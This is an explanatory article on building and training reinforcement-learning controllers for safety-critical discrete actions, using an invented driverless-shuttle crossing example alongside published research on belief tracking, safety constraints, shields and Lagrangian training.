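# Using reinforcement-learning controllers for safety-critical discrete actions

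## How a learned controller chooses among discrete actions it cannot take back

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make decisions by trial and error, without showing it the right answers. The program takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps the controller's observations to actions. The method became famous through the board game Go, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists driving, manufacturing and healthcare among its later applications.

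Some of these controllers choose from a short list of actions (go, wait, brake, climb, open a breaker), see only part of the situation, and can do serious harm with one wrong choice. A good average score is a weak reason to trust such a controller. This is easiest to see in the mathematical model behind the training.

### States, observations and beliefs

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). It is called "Markov" because the next state and the reward are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of future reward, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that reduces later rewards more. Many algorithms find this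 policy using action values. The value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When there are only a few actions, the policy can compute Q(s, a) for each one and choose the action with the highest value.

An MDP assumes that the controller knows the state, but often the controller has only a sensor. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, actions change a hidden state and the controller gets imperfect observations of it, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) points out that a robot that maps its latest observation straight to an action does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. To act well, the robot has to use its past observations and actions.

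Their solution splits the controller in two. One part keeps a belief, meaning the probabilities of the possible hidden states given all observations and actions so far. The other part is a policy that takes the belief as its input. If the model is correct, the belief holds everything in the history that bears on the decision. Bayes' rule updates it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

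The sum adjusts the old belief b for any changes the action and the passage of time may have caused. The factor O then weights each state by how likely the new observation would be in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

### An invented example: the shuttle at the crossing

In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a driverless shuttle is stopped at a railway crossing that is occupied with probability 0.1. Its sensor reads "clear" 90% of the time when the crossing is clear and 5% of the time when it is occupied. After each reading, the shuttle either goes or waits. If it goes when the crossing is occupied, it ends in a collision, which is the hazard (the state the system must avoid), and the penalty is 1000. Each wait has a penalty of 1, and going when the crossing is clear has none. Once the shuttle starts, it cannot stop before the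 rails. The crossing stays either clear or occupied while the shuttle takes its readings.

Because nothing changes between readings, the update only requires multiplying and rescaling. After one "clear", the occupied state has weight 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and the clear state 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance of occupation is 0.005 / 0.815, or about 0.61%. The expected penalty for going is 6.1, so the shuttle should wait. A second, independent "clear" lowers the chance to 0.034% and the expected penalty to 0.34, so the shuttle should go.

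| Readings so far | Chance the crossing is occupied | Expected cost of going | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 100 | wait |
| clear | 0.61% | 6.1 | wait |
| clear, clear (independent) | 0.034% | 0.34 | go |
| clear, clear (same fault in both) | 0.61% | 6.1 | wait |
| occupied | 51% | 514 | wait |
| occupied, occupied, clear, clear (independent) | 3.0% | 30 | wait |

The switch comes at a chance of 0.1%, where the expected penalty for going equals the penalty for one wait. Above that point, an exact comparison would also include any waits after the next one, but they do not change the choice when the expected penalty is 6.1 for going and 1 for waiting. The first row shows why a controller needs the probabilities and not just its best guess. "Clear" is the most likely state from the start, so a shuttle acting on that alone would set off immediately, with an expected penalty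 of 100.

Kaelbling and her co-authors analyze a similar problem. A tiger stands behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The best long-run rule is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard on one side two more times than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference must be five, so a controller with a less accurate sensor has to listen longer and remember more.

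The fourth row of the table deserves more attention than the third. If a software fault serves the same stored image twice, the second "clear" adds no information and the true expected cost of going is still 6.1, but a calculation that assumes independence gives a figure 18 times lower. A partial fault can also change the decision. If the crossing is occupied and the first reading is wrongly "clear", the chance that the second is also wrong is 5% under independence. If that chance is really above about 15%, with everything else unchanged, two "clear" readings no longer justify going. The transition model matters just as much. If there is a 2% chance that a train arrives between the two readings, two "clear" readings leave a 0.15% chance that the crossing is occupied, which is enough to make waiting the better choice.

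### Three ways to carry the past forward

In practice, most learned controllers never compute a belief. The substitute that takes the least computation is a window, in which the policy receives the last few observations together. Four frames are enough for many Atari video games because they show which way things are moving. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) uses a T-shaped maze to show where the window fails. A colour at the start indicates which way to turn at the far end of a long corridor. Only the colour and the junction matter, but the window has to span the whole corridor. If the agent must find its own way and can take extra steps, no fixed length is sure to be enough. Similarly, a shuttle controller with a window of two readings cannot distinguish the third row of the table from the last one, where the chance of a collision is almost 90 times as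 high.

A recurrent network instead keeps a fixed set of numbers, its hidden state, and revises them with each observation. Hausknecht and Stone built one in 2015 as a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that outputs one estimated value per action. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026), it matched the windowed original and coped better with partial observability, although the fixed size of a hidden state limits how much information gets through. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for this success in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. When the environment's state evolves deterministically, a simple linear memory can exactly reproduce the logarithmic scores that determine the belief. At the crossing, each "clear" adds −2.89 to the logarithm of the odds of occupation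 and each "occupied" adds +2.25, so the shuttle only needs to remember one running total. The theorem shows that such a memory exists, but not that a given training run has found it, and inspecting the network's hidden state seldom settles whether it has.

The remaining option is to put an explicit belief filter in front of the policy. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) gives two arguments for it that weigh heavily in safety work. After a failure, investigators can tell whether the belief was wrong or whether the policy chose badly on a correct belief. Designers can also put a limit directly on the probability of a dangerous state. Exact beliefs are too hard to compute in all but the simplest problems, so a particle filter approximates them with a weighted collection of guesses at the hidden state. It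 moves each guess forward through the transition model and reweights it by the latest observation. The policy needs this collection in a compact form, but compression can lose information that matters for control. For example, "the train is probably in the middle" and "the train is at one end or the other" may have the same mean and spread. In the paper's experiments on eight tasks, the encoding that best reconstructed a belief was not necessarily a good input for control.

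### Small changes in score, large changes in action

A steering policy that turns the wheels a tenth of a degree too far can correct the error in its next decision. A shuttle controller choosing between "wait" and "go" has no action in between. Its scores vary smoothly, but a small change in them can switch the action. The shuttle waits if the controller estimates a 0.11% chance that the crossing is occupied, and goes if the estimate is 0.09%.

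*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that if two reward functions differ by at most ε everywhere, their optimal action values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). No such bound holds for the best action, because where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in reward can change which one is best. The paper is about language models, but this part of the theory applies to MDPs in general. Adding a training bonus for keeping choices somewhat random (entropy regularisation) makes the policy vary smoothly with the reward function, at some loss of reward. That tradeoff is doubtful at a crossing, because a randomised policy will occasionally choose "go" when it scores lower.

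Small estimation errors can change which action scores highest. In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a chain of eight decisions, each between two actions that succeed with probability 0.52 and 0.48. They estimated the probabilities from 40 samples per action, took the highest-scoring action each time, and repeated the procedure 500 times with fresh samples. This produced 168 different policies, and 465 on a five-by-five grid. The highest-scoring action changes even faster during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured DQN on Atari games and found that a single update changed the highest-scoring action in about 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed the highest-scoring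 action in about 5% of states after performance had stopped improving.

Much of this is harmless in a video game, and at a true tie a swap makes no difference on average. But the scores are estimates, and an error in the sensor model, like the stored image above, can rank "go" first when waiting is much better. Because of the swaps, a test result applies only to the set of network weights that was tested. After retraining on fresh data, or even one more update, the shuttle may act differently in situations that it had already passed.

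*CAMP in the Odyssey*, a 2025 paper on certified robustness, derives how far an input can shift before the top action may change, and this distance grows with the gap between the best and second-best scores. Where the gap is narrow, Zhang and colleagues propose a tie-breaking rule that checks the actions in a fixed order and takes the first whose score is within a set tolerance of the best. This cut the 168 policies to 12 and the 465 to 56, and the loss from the rule is at most the tolerance times the number of decisions. For the shuttle, the natural order puts "wait" first, so the controller chooses "go" only if it outscores "wait" by more than the tolerance. The rule does not protect against scores that are wrong by more than the tolerance.

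### Actions without a way back

A state is recoverable if some choice of later actions still avoids the hazard. The shuttle is in a recoverable state before it moves, even with a train on the crossing, because it can wait. Once it chooses "go" in front of a train, no later action can avoid the hazard.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured the effect of irreversibility separately from the difficulty of the task. In one of their simulations, a robot arm learns to move objects on a table, and nobody puts back what falls off. As the margin to the table edge shrank, the share of runs that ended permanently stuck rose from 0.10 to 0.95. When they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended stuck. These figures are for robots that learn without resets, so they are weak evidence about the failure rate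 of a finished controller. They do show that the severity of a slip depends on whether the next action can repair it.

Repeated decisions increase the risk. If each decision has a fixed chance ε > 0 of an irreversible error, the chance of making t decisions without one is (1 − ε)^t, which falls towards zero as t grows. If the shuttle always goes at the 0.034% collision risk that the cost comparison approved, the chance of at least one collision is about 29% over 1,000 independent crossings and about 97% over 10,000. The comparison was calculated correctly for a collision penalty of 1000, but the reward can't be used to judge whether that penalty is acceptable.

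Training does not guarantee that a controller will avoid unsafe actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that a learned policy can still choose unsafe actions even when they are penalized, and Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, saw fully trained agents occasionally do so. The safeguards therefore come from outside the reward. Engineers first state which actions are forbidden and how much risk is acceptable. They then train the policy under those limits and add a shield, a component that determines which actions are currently acceptable and blocks the others. Before release, they verify and test the trained policy against the limits. In service, they monitor whether the assumptions behind those checks still hold, such as the independence of two sensor readings. When the assumptions fail, a simpler, separately assured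 backup controller or a person must take over while the system can still recover.

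## Stating which actions are forbidden and how much risk is acceptable

Before anyone trains or checks a controller, someone has to turn "don't hurt anyone" into conditions that a program can test. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson developed for conventional systems, to learned controllers. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that lead to those losses, then a constraint for each hazard. In the paper's example, a drone delivers packages in a forest. One loss is injury to a person, one hazard that leads to it is flying too close to an obstacle, and the constraint is a separation of at least 0.25 m. If the drone does come closer, a further constraint requires the system to detect this and act to prevent a collision.

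A hazard has to be a state of the system that the system never needs to enter. For the shuttle, "on the rails when a train arrives" qualifies. "A train is coming" does not, because the shuttle has no control over trains, and neither does "on the rails", because the shuttle has to cross them.

The constraint also needs a number. Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* cites Texas guidance that vehicles should stop between 15 and 50 feet from the nearest rail. A program can check that range, but not an instruction to "stop at a safe distance". In the incident the article covers, Waymo said its driverless taxi made a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres (8.2 feet) before the tracks at a crossing in Austin in March 2026. Even a controlled stop would break a 15-foot limit if it was 8.2 feet from the rail.

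### Why forbidding the hazard itself is too late

Suppose the shuttle is approaching an occupied crossing at 10 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s², and it decides once a second whether to continue or brake. It needs 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 m to stop, so at 30 m from the rails it can still stop in time. If it continues for one more second, it is 20 m away, and even with full braking it reaches the rails 2.8 seconds later at 4.5 m/s. During those 2.8 seconds it still complies with a rule that forbids only the collision, because it has not hit anything yet.

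Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, use the term "viability kernel" for the set of recoverable states. If F is the set of failure states, the recoverable set is

V = {s : some policy, starting from s, never enters F}

The useful constraint therefore permits only actions that keep the system inside V. The shuttle may continue only if it has at least 35 m left, because it must still have 25 m left a second later. At 30 m its state is recoverable, but only if it brakes.

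This definition assumes that each action has a known result. When the result is uncertain, Könighofer and colleagues require that the controller be able to avoid the hazard whatever the environment does. On a wet road that halves its braking, the shuttle needs 50 m to stop, so it may continue for another second only if it is at least 60 m from the hazard. A specification that covers wet roads must use these larger distances.

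Engineers also have to consider all the hazards together. In the Austin case, BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026) reports that the car detected that stopping before the barrier arm would risk a collision from behind. It stopped between the arm and the tracks. A vehicle may be able to avoid either the rails or a collision from behind, but have no action that avoids both.

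### The types of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. They differ mainly in whether they limit an average or set a limit that must hold in every run. In the table below, U is the set of hazard states, c is a safety cost, H is the horizon (the number of future decisions over which the limit holds), and s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t.

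| Constraint | Formula | Use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reach the hazard | Pr(s_t ∈ U for some t) = 0 | hazards that the controller can rule out | often impossible with noisy sensors |
| Limited probability within a horizon | Pr(s_t ∈ U for some t ≤ H) ≤ δ | rare, severe events | hard to optimise directly; no protection after H |
| Cost budget | E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d | frequent, minor costs such as wear | limits only the average |
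| Cap in every run | Pr(Σ c(s_t, a_t) ≤ K) = 1 | number of switching operations | may run out when an operation is urgent |
| Minimum dwell of D steps | if a_t ≠ a_{t−1}, then a_{t+1} = … = a_{t+D−1} = a_t | equipment that rapid switching damages | may block an urgent action |
| Reach the goal and avoid the hazard | Pr(goal by H, no hazard before it) ≥ 1 − δ | tasks where standing still is no solution | no policy may meet a tight deadline |

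The first type is the strictest, but it is useless on its own at the crossing. A shuttle that must never enter an occupied crossing can only wait, because no number of "clear" readings brings the chance of a train to exactly zero. Absolute rules work better for things the controller can track exactly, such as how often it has operated a breaker.

### How small risks add up

Because risk accumulates over repeated decisions, a limit on probability has to state the period it covers. At 1 in 10,000 per decision, whatever happened before, the chance of reaching the hazard at least once in 10,000 decisions is

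1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Könighofer and colleagues therefore use a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission, the life of a battery or the time a safety procedure takes.

Designers can set a risk limit for each step from the total risk they accept. The chance of at least one hazard is at most the sum of the risks at each step, even when those risks are correlated. Keeping the risk of each crossing below one in a million therefore keeps the total below 1% over 10,000 crossings. The two "clear" readings that justified crossing on cost grounds leave a risk of 340 in a million. Four independent readings leave 1.06 in a million, slightly above the limit, so the shuttle needs five.

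A controller that checks its risk limit afresh at each decision can also exceed that limit overall. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four decisions, a total risk limit of 10%, and a tempting action that carries a 10% risk each time. Suppose a safety check permits any action after which the controller could still keep its future risk within 10%. It permits the risky action at the first step because the controller could act safely from then on. It permits the action at every later step for the same reason, so a policy that takes it all four times passes every check but has a 34% chance of failure. Counting the risk already taken prevents this, but the resulting rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

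### Cost budgets and rules over time

A cost budget limits the expected total of a safety cost that is counted separately from reward. This total has the same mathematical form as the reward total, so many training algorithms can handle it. But a budget of 0.05 violations per episode (one complete run of the task) allows both a policy that commits one violation every 20 episodes and a policy that commits ten violations in one episode out of every 200. Neither is acceptable if a violation is a collision with a train. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, note that it is difficult to find a threshold that guarantees no visit to an unsafe state.

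Discounting weakens the budget further. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a violation, so a policy whose violations all come that late could have one in 37% of episodes and still meet the budget of 0.05. There is seldom a good reason to discount a safety cost when episodes have limited length.

A cap that must hold in every run is easier to check. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on a total is equivalent to a limit on each step, provided the controller keeps track of the remaining budget. For a circuit breaker that may operate six times a day, the budget starts at six and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the controller may not operate the breaker again that day. If routine switching has used all six operations, the breaker cannot respond to a fault, so the specification should reserve one or two for emergencies.

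Rules that span several time steps also need memory. To enforce a minimum dwell time, the controller must store its last action and how long ago it switched. Könighofer and colleagues describe the general method, in which engineers translate the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the rule, and combine it with the model of the system. Breaking the rule then becomes one more unsafe state to avoid.

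If "reach the goal" has no deadline, a violation can't be shown from any finite record, because the shuttle might still cross later. Zeitler and colleagues also show that there may be no best policy under such a rule. If delay earns reward, the shuttle can always score higher by setting off later, but it breaks the rule if it never sets off. They prove that there are still policies arbitrarily close to the best score. Adding a deadline, such as "cross within ten minutes", makes the rule checkable.

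### Why a penalty in the reward is not a constraint

The shuttle's switching point of 0.1% follows from its two penalties but does not appear in the reward. If passengers complain about delays and the operator raises the penalty for waiting from 1 to 5, the accepted risk rises to about 0.5%, even though the collision penalty is unchanged. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes this argument about deep learning in general. A change in the accepted risk is visible to everyone when the limit is stated, but it can pass for routine tuning when it is made through a penalty weight.

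The hidden figure can be alarming. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined nine reward functions from published research, one of them for a racing game. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to a car that stayed parked. For the others, the authors calculated the success probability p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

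G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. The strictest of the nine would still approve a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the authors' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One objection is that a realistic collision penalty would teach an unskilled policy never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that training can start from a reasonable policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value.

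Massiani and colleagues prove that if the controller can avoid failure entirely, any penalty above some finite size makes every optimal policy safe without harming its performance on the task. The required size grows quickly with the delay between a mistake and the failure it causes. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives 50 steps later has 1/194 of its nominal weight. The proof assumes exact values and deterministic dynamics, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds for neural networks.

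When the specification allows some risk, the guarantee no longer holds. In another of their examples, a controller can stay safe for no reward or take a rewarding action that leads to failure, and the risk limit allows the rewarding action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes the rewarding action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, all mixtures of the two actions score the same, including certain failure, so no penalty singles out the policy that the limit calls for.

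Penalties can still be a good way to train. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed an algorithm built for constraints, and Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, which for a shuttle might include a smooth ride. Testers need a stated limit to compare the finished policy with, whatever the training method.

### Operating conditions and the action that counts as safe

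The calculations above assume braking at 2 m/s², independent sensor readings and no train arriving between readings. The specification has to list such assumptions as ranges, because the constraints are justified only within them. Senczyszyn and colleagues look for these ranges by disturbing the trained controller. For the drone, the disturbances include wind of up to 40 mph, sensor delays of up to five frames and obstructions that hide up to half the field of view. Operators can narrow the ranges later. After the Austin incident, Waymo temporarily restricted travel through similar crossings, according to CBS News' *Riders share views on Waymo safety after viral incident videos*. The specification should also state whether the limits apply during training, since many algorithms aim to meet them only after training.

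Even "wait" or "brake" can be unsafe in some situations, so neither can be specified as safe everywhere. Senczyszyn and colleagues count a missing or late action as unsafe if it leads to a hazard, so waiting needs the same analysis as going. On Monday, November 16, 2026, a driverless Waymo backed through the crossing gates of a San Diego trolley line, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck* describes a video in which the car is stopped across the line with the warning lights flashing, then reverses through the lowered barrier as a train approaches. The transit agency is investigating. The car would have stayed on the tracks if it had followed either "when in doubt, wait" or "never drive through a lowered gate" without exception.

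The same holds for the shuttle once it is on the rails. If a train has a 2% chance of arriving in each interval between readings, waiting there for ten intervals carries an 18% risk. The safe action is to leave by whichever end is free. The shuttle may therefore "go" only if there is also room for it on the far side.

When no action meets every limit, Könighofer and colleagues suggest using either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the action with the lowest estimated risk. The second option adapts to the situation, but the risk estimates may be poor in situations that nobody expected. A predefined action avoids that problem if engineers choose one for each region, such as braking before the rails and driving off them if the vehicle is already there. Engineers also have to rank the constraints in advance, so that the controller breaks a barrier rather than risking a collision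 with a train.

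## Training the policy under a cost budget

Researchers call a Markov decision process with a cost budget a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward under π, J_c(π) is the expected total of the safety cost c(s, a), and d is the budget.

Such a budget is a good way to limit brake wear on the shuttle. Suppose the shuttle must stop at the crossing on every trip, and can brake either early and gently or late and hard. Braking late saves time and earns a reward of 17, but each hard stop has a cost of 1. Braking early has a reward and a cost of 0. The operator allows an average of 0.4 hard stops per trip.

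### Adjusting the price of a violation

Designers who use a fixed penalty in the reward have to find the right weight by trial and error. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested several weights on six tasks built on the video game Doom. In one task, the agent should collect health items and avoid poisonous ones. It picked up 23 poisonous items per episode with a weight of 0.5 and 6 with a weight of 1. With a weight of 2 it picked up almost none, but it also stopped collecting health items.

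Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. They combine the reward and the constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is called the multiplier, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. Training looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier that minimises it. The standard algorithm, which *CSPO* (2026) sets out in compact form, alternates between two steps:

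1. Improve the policy for the combined reward r − λc, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Measure the policy's average cost and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

This is called a primal-dual method because the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier λ is the dual variable. The table shows the method applied to the shuttle, with η = 10 and λ starting at zero. Late braking scores 17 − λ and early braking scores 0. Each round selects the policy with the higher score.

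| Round | λ | Score for late braking | Chosen policy | Hard stops per trip | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 17 | late | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | late | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | late | 1 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 | −1 | early | 0 | 14 |
| 5 | 14 | 3 | late | 1 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | −3 | early | 0 | 16 |
| 7 | 16 | 1 | late | 1 | 22 |
| 8 | 22 | −5 | early | 0 | 18 |

After round 8 the multiplier is back at 18, so rounds 4 to 8 repeat forever. The policy brakes late in two of those five rounds, so the average over the cycle is exactly 0.4 hard stops per trip. But no single round produces a policy with that average. If training stops after round 7, the shuttle brakes hard on every trip, which is two and a half times the budget.

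The best policy under this budget brakes late on a random 40% of trips and earns 6.8 on average. A neural network can represent this mixture, and it changes gradually instead of jumping from one extreme to the other. It can still overshoot in the same way, depending on how fast the policy and the multiplier change.

### Results with discrete actions

The most common version of this method is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. An older alternative is constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017. According to *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), CPO solves a small optimisation problem at each update to find the policy with the highest expected reward within the cost limit, among policies close to the current one. The reward and cost are estimates, so a policy's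 estimated cost can be within the limit while its real cost exceeds it. In *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a rival method, CPO's costs stayed close to or above the limit during training, and those of Lagrangian methods stayed above it.

The Doom tasks are a useful test for controllers that choose discrete actions from partial information. The agent sees a 90-degree view, remembers the past through a recurrent network, and chooses among 6 to 54 actions, depending on the task. On the easiest level of the health-item task, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO without a constraint picked up 52 poisonous items per episode and earned a reward of 51. PPO-Lagrangian picked up 5.3 and earned 36. In a shooting task, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the number of bystanders killed per episode from 41 to 5.6, and the reward fell from 79 to 29. These reductions are large, but a policy that still kills more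 than five bystanders per episode is successful only relative to its cost budget.

A budget of zero did not solve this. In that setting, the first violation ended the episode or wiped out most of the agent's progress. PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks, and its average cost was still above zero in five. The paper suggests lowering the budget to zero in stages but does not test this.

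*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) measured the percentage of episodes without violations. In a small version of Pac-Man with a target of 99%, CPO reached 97.3% and PPO-Lagrangian 89.1%, although CPO earned only half as much reward. The paper's own method, which replaces actions it estimates to be unsafe, also missed the target unless it had the exact transition probabilities. In a bridge-crossing task, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both met the 95% target but earned no reward, as a shuttle would if it never set off, while other methods earned nearly the maximum.

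A constraint can even make violations more frequent. Goodall and Belardinelli also trained agents on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Adding a Lagrangian method to the same base algorithm cut the violation rate by about 90%, and the reward by about three quarters. Another rule required the submarine to avoid enemies, keep enough oxygen and surface only with a diver on board. Here the Lagrangian method raised the violation rate from 0.053% to 0.098%, and the reward again fell sharply. A plausible explanation is that the constrained agent had become a worse player, since this rule requires mostly what a good player would do anyway.

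### Why the multiplier oscillates

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the multiplier update to integral control, in which a controller reacts to the sum of past errors. A neural-network policy needs many updates to respond to a higher multiplier, and the multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over budget. When the cost reaches the budget, the multiplier is too high, and it starts to fall only once the policy has become too cautious. It then falls too far, and the cost goes over budget again.

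Their remedy is to react to the present error and its trend as well. If e is the latest cost minus the budget, the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past e) + K_D × (latest change in e))

where the three constants K set the strength of each term. Engineers call this a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. It helped in the Doom tasks. On the hardest level of the health-item task, the plain multiplier led to 9.7 poisonous items per episode and a reward of 8. The PID version led to 5.1 items and a reward of 13.5. A human player picked up 4.2 poisonous items and earned 37, so there were much better policies within the same budget.

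The relative speed of the two updates also matters. Convergence proofs usually assume that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can settle at each value of the multiplier. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) found the opposite in the default settings of three reference implementations. The multiplier's step size was up to 167 times the policy's in one and up to 117 times in the other two. The proofs do not cover these settings, but there is a practical reason for them, since a slow multiplier leaves the constraint violated for a long time. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a rapidly growing multiplier inflated the updates of Lagrangian driving policies until their performance and safety oscillated, though the experiment used only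 one random seed.

Baelde identifies another cause of oscillation. In the three implementations, the policy update uses a learned estimate of the cost, while the multiplier update uses the measured cost. If conditions change in a regular cycle, such as daily traffic, the learned estimate lags behind the measurement, and this mismatch can cause growing oscillations. Using the same estimate for both updates removes this cause, but any bias in that estimate then shifts the cost at which training settles. The mathematics applies to a simplified linear model near the optimum, but Baelde also observed the effect in a trained agent.

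*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that affect the cost and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation than with PID. But *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation near the limit as common.

Even without oscillation, a policy usually exceeds its budget early in training. In the shuttle example, the first three rounds exceed it because the multiplier starts at zero. The PID agent in the health-item task similarly began by moving at random and hitting walls, then collected items greedily at high cost, then hardly moved, and only later learned to collect many items within the budget. This kind of training should therefore take place in a simulator. Afterwards, engineers should freeze one policy and measure its cost over fresh episodes, because an average over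 the last stretch of training can hide swings in both directions.

### When the state is hidden

A POMDP with a cost budget is a constrained POMDP. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for learning in this setting that covers both reward and cost after a finite number of rounds. The method treats a window of the last l + 1 observations and the l actions between them as if it were the state, and runs the primal-dual loop on these windows. In each round, it multiplies the probability of every action by exp(η₁Q), where Q is the action's value for the combined reward r − λc and η₁ is a step size. It rescales the probabilities to add up to one, then updates the multiplier λ.

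The window leaves out older observations, so the guarantee requires their influence to fade. Imagine two controllers that hold different beliefs, take the same action and receive the same observation. Each time this happens, the distance between their beliefs must shrink to at most 1 − κ times what it was, for some κ between 0 and 1. If the cost per step is between 0 and 1, a policy's expected total cost in the window model then differs from its real expected cost by at most

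δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

The same bound holds for reward.

With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the bound δ(l) is 200 × 0.5^l. The discounted total cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the bound is uninformative for windows shorter than l = 5. It is 6.25 at l = 5 and about 0.2 at l = 10. To ensure that a policy meets the real budget d, the designer can train it with the tighter budget d − δ(l). If the real budget is 1, the tighter budget is about 0.8 at l = 10, but at l = 5 it is −5.25, which no policy can meet.

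Longer windows need much more memory because the algorithm keeps a table with separate action probabilities for each full window. With 4 possible observations and 3 actions, there are 4¹¹ × 3¹⁰, or about 2.5 × 10¹¹, full windows at l = 10. A neural network could take the window as input without such a table, but the proof does not extend to that case.

The shuttle's crossing also fails the fading condition. Suppose one belief gives a 1% chance that the crossing is occupied and another gives 50%. After an "occupied" reading, these rise to 8.8% and 90%, so the difference grows from 49 to 82 percentage points. The crossing does not change between readings, so an old reading remains as informative as a new one. The condition is more likely to hold where the hidden state changes quickly compared with how much each observation reveals.

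Zaccaria and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid of 49 cells. A robot receives one of five observations, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and 10% of the time the observation is drawn at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. The budget for the discounted total cost is 0.692. The guarantee applies to the average over all the policies that training produces, not to the last policy, so the researchers trained for 10,000 rounds and picked one of the 10,000 policies at random for each test episode.

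| Policy | Average reward | Average cost (budget 0.692) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only (l = 0) | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| Window with l = 2 | 2.75 | 1.02 |
| Window with l = 4 | 3.33 | 0.93 |
| Window with l = 4, trained without the budget | 3.53 | 1.61 |
| Full belief, model known | 3.43 | 0.68 |
| Position visible, model known | 4.16 | 0.69 |

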